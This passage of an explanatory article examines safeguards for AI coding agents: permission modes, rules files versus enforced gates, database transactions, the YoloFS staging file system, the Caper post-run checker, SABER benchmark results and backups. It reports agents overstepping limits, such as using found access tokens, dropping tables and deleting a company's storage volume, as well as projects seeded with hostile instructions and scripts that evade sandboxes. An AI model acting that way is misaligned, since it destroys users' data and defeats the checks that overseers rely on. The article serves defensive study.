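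Auto mode left much more open than the others, and only a little less than a simple list of permitted tool names, which scored 35.5%. This is partly because Anthropic built auto mode to stop dangerous or unwanted actions, while Ajar also counts a harmless look at a bank balance as unnecessary. The test was also unusual for auto mode because the researchers had to instruct Claude Code to propose each action. When they put that instruction in the user's message, auto mode allowed everything, presumably because it treated the instruction as permission.

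AgentDojo's own checks confirmed only 27% of Ajar's judgements about which actions a task needed, and the rest depend on Ajar's rules. The tasks also use ready-made tools rather than scripts, and a script can combine many actions in one command.

Allowing only the actions in each task's answer key left just 0.2% open, yet still permitted 91% of the steps that tasks needed. Very narrow permissions can evidently allow useful work when somebody knows the right steps in advance, but nobody has an answer key for a real request.

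### A rules file and an enforced gate

Many teams write an agent's limits in a text file that it reads at the start, such as `AGENTS.md`. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, compared such a file with a gate, a filter that blocks forbidden requests without using a model. With the harnesses' permission prompts turned off, three agents (Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) worked on small projects that tempted them to do something forbidden, such as use a powerful access token they had found or send a token to an address planted in the project. Some runs had no file, some had a file with the rules, and some had a neutral file of similar length.

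With the gate in place, agents tried to cross a boundary in three of 45 runs without a file and in two of 45 runs with the rules. All five attempts came from OpenCode, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. Without the gate, agents given the neutral file crossed a boundary in four of 60 runs.

That comparison can't show whether the rules prevented anything. Because of an error in Dhuri's script, both the runs with no file and the runs with the rules always had the gate in front of the three boundaries that involved web requests. Nobody knows how many of those agents would have crossed without it. Each condition also had only 15 runs per boundary, below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set in advance for a verdict.

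Of Dhuri's nine predictions, four received no verdict for this reason, three were inconclusive, and one went untested because it depended on another. The remaining prediction, about the cost of using a rules file, was partly supported, but only for Claude Code. The rules may have changed OpenCode's behaviour. It successfully used an access token it had found in all five runs without a file and in none of the five with the rules, although the gate blocked one attempt.

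The file's clearest effect was unwanted. In a separate set of ordinary programming tasks, adding the file lowered Codex's score on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%. One rule was that certain requests must carry a key that prevents the program from processing them twice. Codex applied this rule to parts of the program where the task hadn't asked for it, which caused the hidden tests to fail. Three other agents read the same file, and their scores barely changed. Codex's reading was defensible, since another rule in the file was to choose the strictest interpretation when a requirement was unclear.

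A gate doesn't depend on how an agent reads a sentence, but somebody has to specify what it should block. Dhuri could do that because the experiment's boundaries were known in advance, which partly explains the gate's perfect record. A gate in front of the shop's database could reliably block `DELETE`, but one that blocks only the deletions the employee didn't want would be much harder to write.

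## Can a script's effects be reviewed before they are kept?

Suppose the shop's employee asks an agent to delete old test accounts, and the agent treats any account with "test" in its email address as one. The employee could read the query and find nothing wrong with it. But the database can also run the query without making the result permanent:

```sql
BEGIN;
DELETE FROM customers WHERE email LIKE '%test%' RETURNING name, email;
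ROLLBACK;
```

`BEGIN` opens a transaction, a group of changes that the database keeps or discards together. The next line deletes the matching rows and returns a list of them. Other users still see these customers because the transaction hasn't ended. According to PostgreSQL's manual, `ROLLBACK` then discards "all the updates made by the transaction", whereas `COMMIT` would have kept them. If the list contains 40 invented accounts and a paying customer called Anna Testa, the employee can spot the mistake before the shop has lost anything.

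This works only if the script doesn't control how the transaction ends. The database library in `inactive.py` commits automatically when its `with` block finishes without an error, so a deletion there would be permanent before anyone saw the list. The harness, or a small service in front of the database, would have to hold the connection and wait for the employee to approve or reject the deletion. It couldn't wait long, because the open transaction locks the deleted rows, and Anna Testa might be unable to log in until the employee responds.

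### An early proposal for language models

Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *GoEX*, proposed this approach for language models in general. They argue that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than the code that produces it. They accept that there are exceptions, such as audit reports, where checking the process may be better.

Their software, GoEx, offers two ways to undo a change to a database. The first is to hold a transaction open until the user commits it or rolls it back, which is reliable but slows the database and can make other users wait. The second is to make the change at once and have the model write another command that reverses it. Nobody has to wait, but the model may get the reversal wrong, so GoEx first tries both commands on a small imitation of the database. For files, GoEx uses Git to undo changes and confines the agent to one project folder.

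When an action cannot be undone, such as sending an email, GoEx limits the agent's credentials instead. Patil and colleagues describe the design but report no experiments with it.

Claude Code also has an undo function called rewind, but it restores only what the agent changed with the harness's file-editing tools. Anthropic warns that rewind doesn't track files changed by shell commands, so if a script empties a folder, rewind can't bring the contents back.

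### How YoloFS holds changes back

Zhong and colleagues, who collected the 290 reports of misused file access, built a file system called YoloFS to fill this gap. It sits between the agent's commands and the real files, so it handles every change the same way, whether made by `rm`, a Python script or a compiled program.

Suppose an agent runs `make package`, and the packaging script deletes the project's source folder, `src/`, once it has made the package. YoloFS records the deletion but leaves the real folder alone. The agent's next command finds no `src/`, as it would after a real deletion, while the employee's own editor can still open the files. Holding changes apart from the real files in this way is called staging. (It is unrelated to the staging environments that companies use for testing.)

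When the command ends, YoloFS takes a snapshot of the staged state and shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent sees that the command deleted `src/`, it can return to the previous snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps the abandoned state too, so the agent can also reverse that return.

Staging can't undo a read, such as an agent reading a password. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before a command opens a file in a sensitive place, by default anywhere in the home directory outside the project. The running command pauses until the user answers, and YoloFS refuses access if no answer comes in time. The prompt shows a path, such as `~/.ssh/id_rsa`, instead of a command. The user can save the answer as a rule for that path, which applies whatever program tries to open it.

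At the end of the session, the user sees the net changes and decides whether to commit them to the real files. The agent can't commit them itself, because its commands run inside YoloFS's view of the files, and the kernel rejects any request from there to commit changes or change an access rule.

In the researchers' measurements, reading and writing staged files was about as fast as on an ordinary Linux file system, regardless of the number of snapshots.

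### What the tests of YoloFS found

Zhong and colleagues first gave agents 11 routine jobs, such as running a code formatter, in which the tool also did hidden damage. The code that did the damage was visible in a short script in some projects and inside a compiled program in others.

On its own, Claude Code let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 jobs and asked the user in the other one. Codex asked in all 11, but only because its sandbox had stopped the command, and the prompt didn't mention the damage. With YoloFS, Claude Code noticed the damage and undid it in eight jobs. In one of these, it saw that a code style checker had deleted two files, found this unusual and restored the earlier snapshot.

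In the other three jobs, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. In one, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal deployment behaviour. The damage was only staged, so a user could still have rejected it. No user took part, so it is unknown whether one would have.

The researchers also ran 112 routine tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file. With YoloFS, Claude Code completed 99% of them, compared with 98% without it, and averaged 0.4 interruptions per task instead of 0.9. Codex did as well without YoloFS, completing every task with an average of 0.4 interruptions. The interruption figures include only questions that held up the agent, not the final review, which is the main thing a user has to do with YoloFS.

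### How Caper judges a command after running it

In YoloFS, the agent that ran the command makes the first judgement of its effects and leaves the rest to the user. In Caper, which Wu, Chen and colleagues built for cases like the two versions of `make clean`, a separate permission checker makes that judgement.

Caper runs the agent's commands in a container with no network access. Before each command, it takes a snapshot of the container. It runs the command while recording its system calls, and withholds the output from the agent. It writes a report of the effects based on this record and a comparison of the files before and after. The report lists changed files (with the changed lines, for small text files), attempts to use the network, and any reading of passwords or keys. The full record is often tens of kilobytes long, but the median report is 0.9 kilobytes.

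The checker, a language model, receives the user's request, the conversation, the command and the report. If it approves, Caper keeps the changes and passes the output to the agent. The command has then run exactly once, so its effects are the ones the checker judged, and a file can't change between the check and the run. If the checker blocks the command, Caper restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

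Caper stopped the `make migrate` command that had dropped three tables when it ran under Claude Code's auto mode. Caper's report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the checker blocked the command because data had disappeared and there was no backup. The agent then read the migration script, copied the database and ran only that script, which left the tables intact.

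### Tests on SABER and YoloFS-Ext

The researchers tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first, from *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), has 716 tasks for agents working in small software projects. In 289 of them, a project file or a tool's output contains hostile instructions. Another 186 contain nothing hostile but offer a risky shortcut, such as resetting a whole database when a small change would do. In the remaining 241, something in the project, such as a comment or a settings file, shows that the requested action would be unsafe there.

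Hu and colleagues score each run by applying fixed rules to the commands and their effects, and a language model can add harms that the rules missed. They tested 13 models with no permission checker. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, did harm in 54.7% of runs, excluding those in which it failed at the task or refused without good reason. The models did worst when the warning was in the project's own files. They did harm in 82.5% of those runs, and many of them went ahead even though they could evidently have found the warning.

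Wu, Chen and colleagues used 682 of these tasks. The second set, YoloFS-Ext, is their 102 pairs of dangerous tasks and harmless twins, which they built by expanding the hidden-damage jobs from the YoloFS project. They compared Caper with six other systems, including a version of YoloFS:

| | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext dangerous tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext dangerous tasks completed safely | Harmless twins blocked |
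|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

None of the six did better than auto mode on SABER, and none did better than YoloFS on the second set. The first row can't be compared with the 54.7% above, because the agent was a different model and the researchers counted harm differently.

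The same checker blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins when it had only a prediction of a command's effects, but just one of 102 when it had the observed effects. The one-in-102 figure covers only the command that completes the task. Caper blocked at least one command in 107 of the 204 tasks, and since only 102 were dangerous, at least five harmless tasks had a command blocked.

These numbers warrant caution because the researchers ran each task only once per system. They also built the second benchmark around the kind of harm Caper was designed to catch, and corrected SABER's scoring rules, which had sometimes counted writing a script as running it. But Caper also had the lowest rate under the original rules, at 9.0% against 16.0% for auto mode, and its lead in preventing harm on both sets of tasks is larger than chance would easily produce.

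The comparison puts YoloFS at a disadvantage. The researchers reproduced its change summaries and undo commands, but they scored the staged files as the agent left them, before any user could reject the changes. The 35.3% is therefore the share of dangerous tasks that left harmful changes for a user to accept or reject. The result also depended heavily on whether the agent noticed the harm. Of the 102 dangerous tasks, only three of the 66 in which the agent undid something ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 in which it undid nothing.

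Caper did no better than auto mode on SABER's tasks about destroying data, the type of harm most relevant here. Of those tasks, 14.3% ended in harm with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode, a difference of about one task. Caper's large gains came in other categories, such as leaked information and tampering with code. A checker that sees a deletion must still decide whether the user wanted it, and SABER's requests leave more doubt about that than YoloFS-Ext's, where a formatter clearly should not delete documents.

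Caper also has drawbacks. With Caper, agents safely completed 48.6% of SABER tasks, compared with 57.4% with no checker, although they more often stopped or asked the user before doing harm. A typical decision took 3.2 seconds, plus half a second for the snapshot and the recording. That adds up to about 18 minutes over a session of 300 commands, which is a long delay for an agent but far less than the three hours a person would need to read the commands, and nobody has to be present for it.

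### What a rollback can't reach

A rollback restores only what the snapshot covers. If a script sends an email, deletes a storage volume at a cloud provider or uploads a password, restoring the laptop's files undoes none of that. Wu, Chen and colleagues say this is why YoloFS did no better on SABER than having no checker, since some SABER tasks involve sending credentials away.

Caper avoids the problem by cutting off the network, which also stops legitimate work. The agent can't download a software library, and the shop's customer report can't reach its database. An administrator could allow access to a few addresses, such as the sites that supply libraries, because a rollback removes whatever the container downloads from them. Allowing access to the database wouldn't be safe, because deletions there happen outside the container, where a rollback can't undo them. The researchers also suggest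 a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder answer. The checker could then see what a script tried to send, but the employee would get a useless report filled with placeholder customers.

The shop would therefore need to stage each kind of effect in a different place. YoloFS or Caper could hold back changes to files, and a transaction could hold back changes to the customer table. The two would not be linked, so the employee might accept one set of changes and forget the other. For emails, the nearest equivalent is a drafts folder, where the script saves messages for a person to send.

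A single run may also be a poor guide to what a program does later. A script can behave differently on the first day of the month, and a malicious one can check whether it is in a sandbox and, if so, delay its harmful actions. Someone can also split a harmful change into several commands that each look harmless. Neither benchmark includes an attacker who adapts to Caper in this way.

Holding changes back creates a delay, during which the facts behind an approval may change. Santos-Grueiro tested this with agents that fixed a bug and then tried to publish the fix to the live system after someone had withdrawn permission. The publishing service published all 12 changes from three leading models when it checked only that the code was the expected version, and none when it also checked the permission at the moment of publishing.

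### Would anyone read the list of changes?

Staging replaces many small prompts with one large review, and a user who is tired of prompts may accept a long list of changes without reading it. In a performance test modelled on a programmer's work on the Linux kernel, Zhong and colleagues committed more than 100,000 files at the end of one session, most of them presumably produced by the compiler. A user could easily miss a deleted document in a list that long.

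Nobody seems to have tested this objection directly. In the YoloFS experiments, a program answered "allow" to every access question, and no person reviewed any staged changes. Caper's tests used a model as the reviewer.

The closest evidence comes from people reviewing code, and it is mixed. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), researchers watched developers work with the Cursor agent. The developers looked at the changed lines or the agent's explanation after 75% of its responses. After 23% of their prompts, they checked nothing beyond watching the agent work. They may have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being watched.

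Ordinary projects look worse. *Information Needs in Code Review* (2026) cites research in which about 80% of pull requests written partly by AI, from people who didn't own the project, were merged without explicit review. A study cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) found that other agents do a substantial part of the reviewing that does happen. A list of staged files may be even easier to skip, because it appears just when the user thinks the job is done, while a pull request at least arrives as a separate item with somebody's name on it.

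A better display might help. In *Rasoi*, Sahni (2026) gave 12 developers a tool that draws how an agent's edits change the structure of their code. The developers used it on their own projects for a week and found that it helped them notice unexpected changes and see whether the agent had stayed within the task. For staged files, a simple first step would be to separate new files from deletions and overwrites of files that existed before the session. The 100,000 compiled files would then take up one line, and the missing document would be near the top.

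But a summary can also hide harmful changes. When Wu, Chen and colleagues removed the changed lines from Caper's reports and left only file names and sizes, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm rose from 7.8% to 13.7%. Nearly all the extra failures involved files that a tool had overwritten, which look much like edited files in such a report. An engineer at a financial company, interviewed for *Who Approved This?* (2026), has agents read code changes and then checks their findings. The study notes that a person who works this way can miss whatever the agents missed.

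### Delayed deletion

A service can also use delayed deletion, which hides an item at once but destroys it only later, so that people have time to object. After the PocketOS loss, Railway extended its 48-hour delay to deletion requests from programs. Abdelwahab explains that these requests had taken effect immediately because automated systems had come to rely on immediate deletion.

The delay protects only deletions that go through the service that provides it. After Railway made this change, a customer posting as docrocket-mad lost the bookings and financial records of a children's education business. The customer asked for help in the forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, hoping Railway could recover the data as it had for PocketOS. A reply explained that the PocketOS agent had deleted a storage volume, which Railway can restore. Here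 the volume was intact, and the tables had been removed by a command inside the database, which Railway saw as ordinary use. The customer had kept a copy of the damaged database's files and was trying to reconstruct the data from its log of changes.

The shop could build its own deletion delay into the customer table. To delete a customer, the website would write the date in a `deleted_at` column and stop showing that customer, and a separate job would remove the row after 30 days. The website's role would then no longer need permission to delete from the table. If it kept that permission, an agent's script could still send a `DELETE` and skip the delay. Even without it, the role could still overwrite a customer's details.

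### Backups the script can't delete

If all of this fails, the shop needs a copy of the data that the script could not have changed or deleted. PocketOS had backups, but they were in the volume that the agent deleted. Railway had documented this risk in a line quoted in The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets*: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*. The Steam user who lost an external drive in 2015 had made the same mistake on a smaller scale, since the account that could delete the originals could also delete the copies.

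Separate credentials matter more here than separate machines. A backup in another country is no safer than one on the same disk if the laptop holds a key that can erase both. The safest arrangement is for the backup system to fetch the data itself, connecting to the database each night with a read-only role and storing the copy under an account whose password isn't on the laptop or the web server. If the laptop has to upload the copy instead, its credential should allow it to add new backups but not to delete or replace old ones. Some storage services can also block the deletion of a copy before a set date, even by an administrator.

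Restoring a nightly backup still loses any changes made since it was taken. If the backup dates from 2 a.m. and a script empties the customer table at 4 p.m., the shop loses 14 hours of new registrations. PostgreSQL can reduce this loss by continuously archiving its log of changes, which lets an administrator rebuild the database as it was at 3:59 p.m. The archive needs the same protection as the backups. The administrator would normally rebuild the data in a second database and copy the missing customers into the live one, because replacing the live database would erase every order placed since the deletion.

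Somebody also has to notice the loss while a good copy still exists. An empty customer table would stop the website within minutes. But if a script deletes only the records of customers who haven't logged in this year, few of them will be there to report the problem. If the shop keeps backups for 30 days, the last copy of those records could be gone before anyone looks for them.
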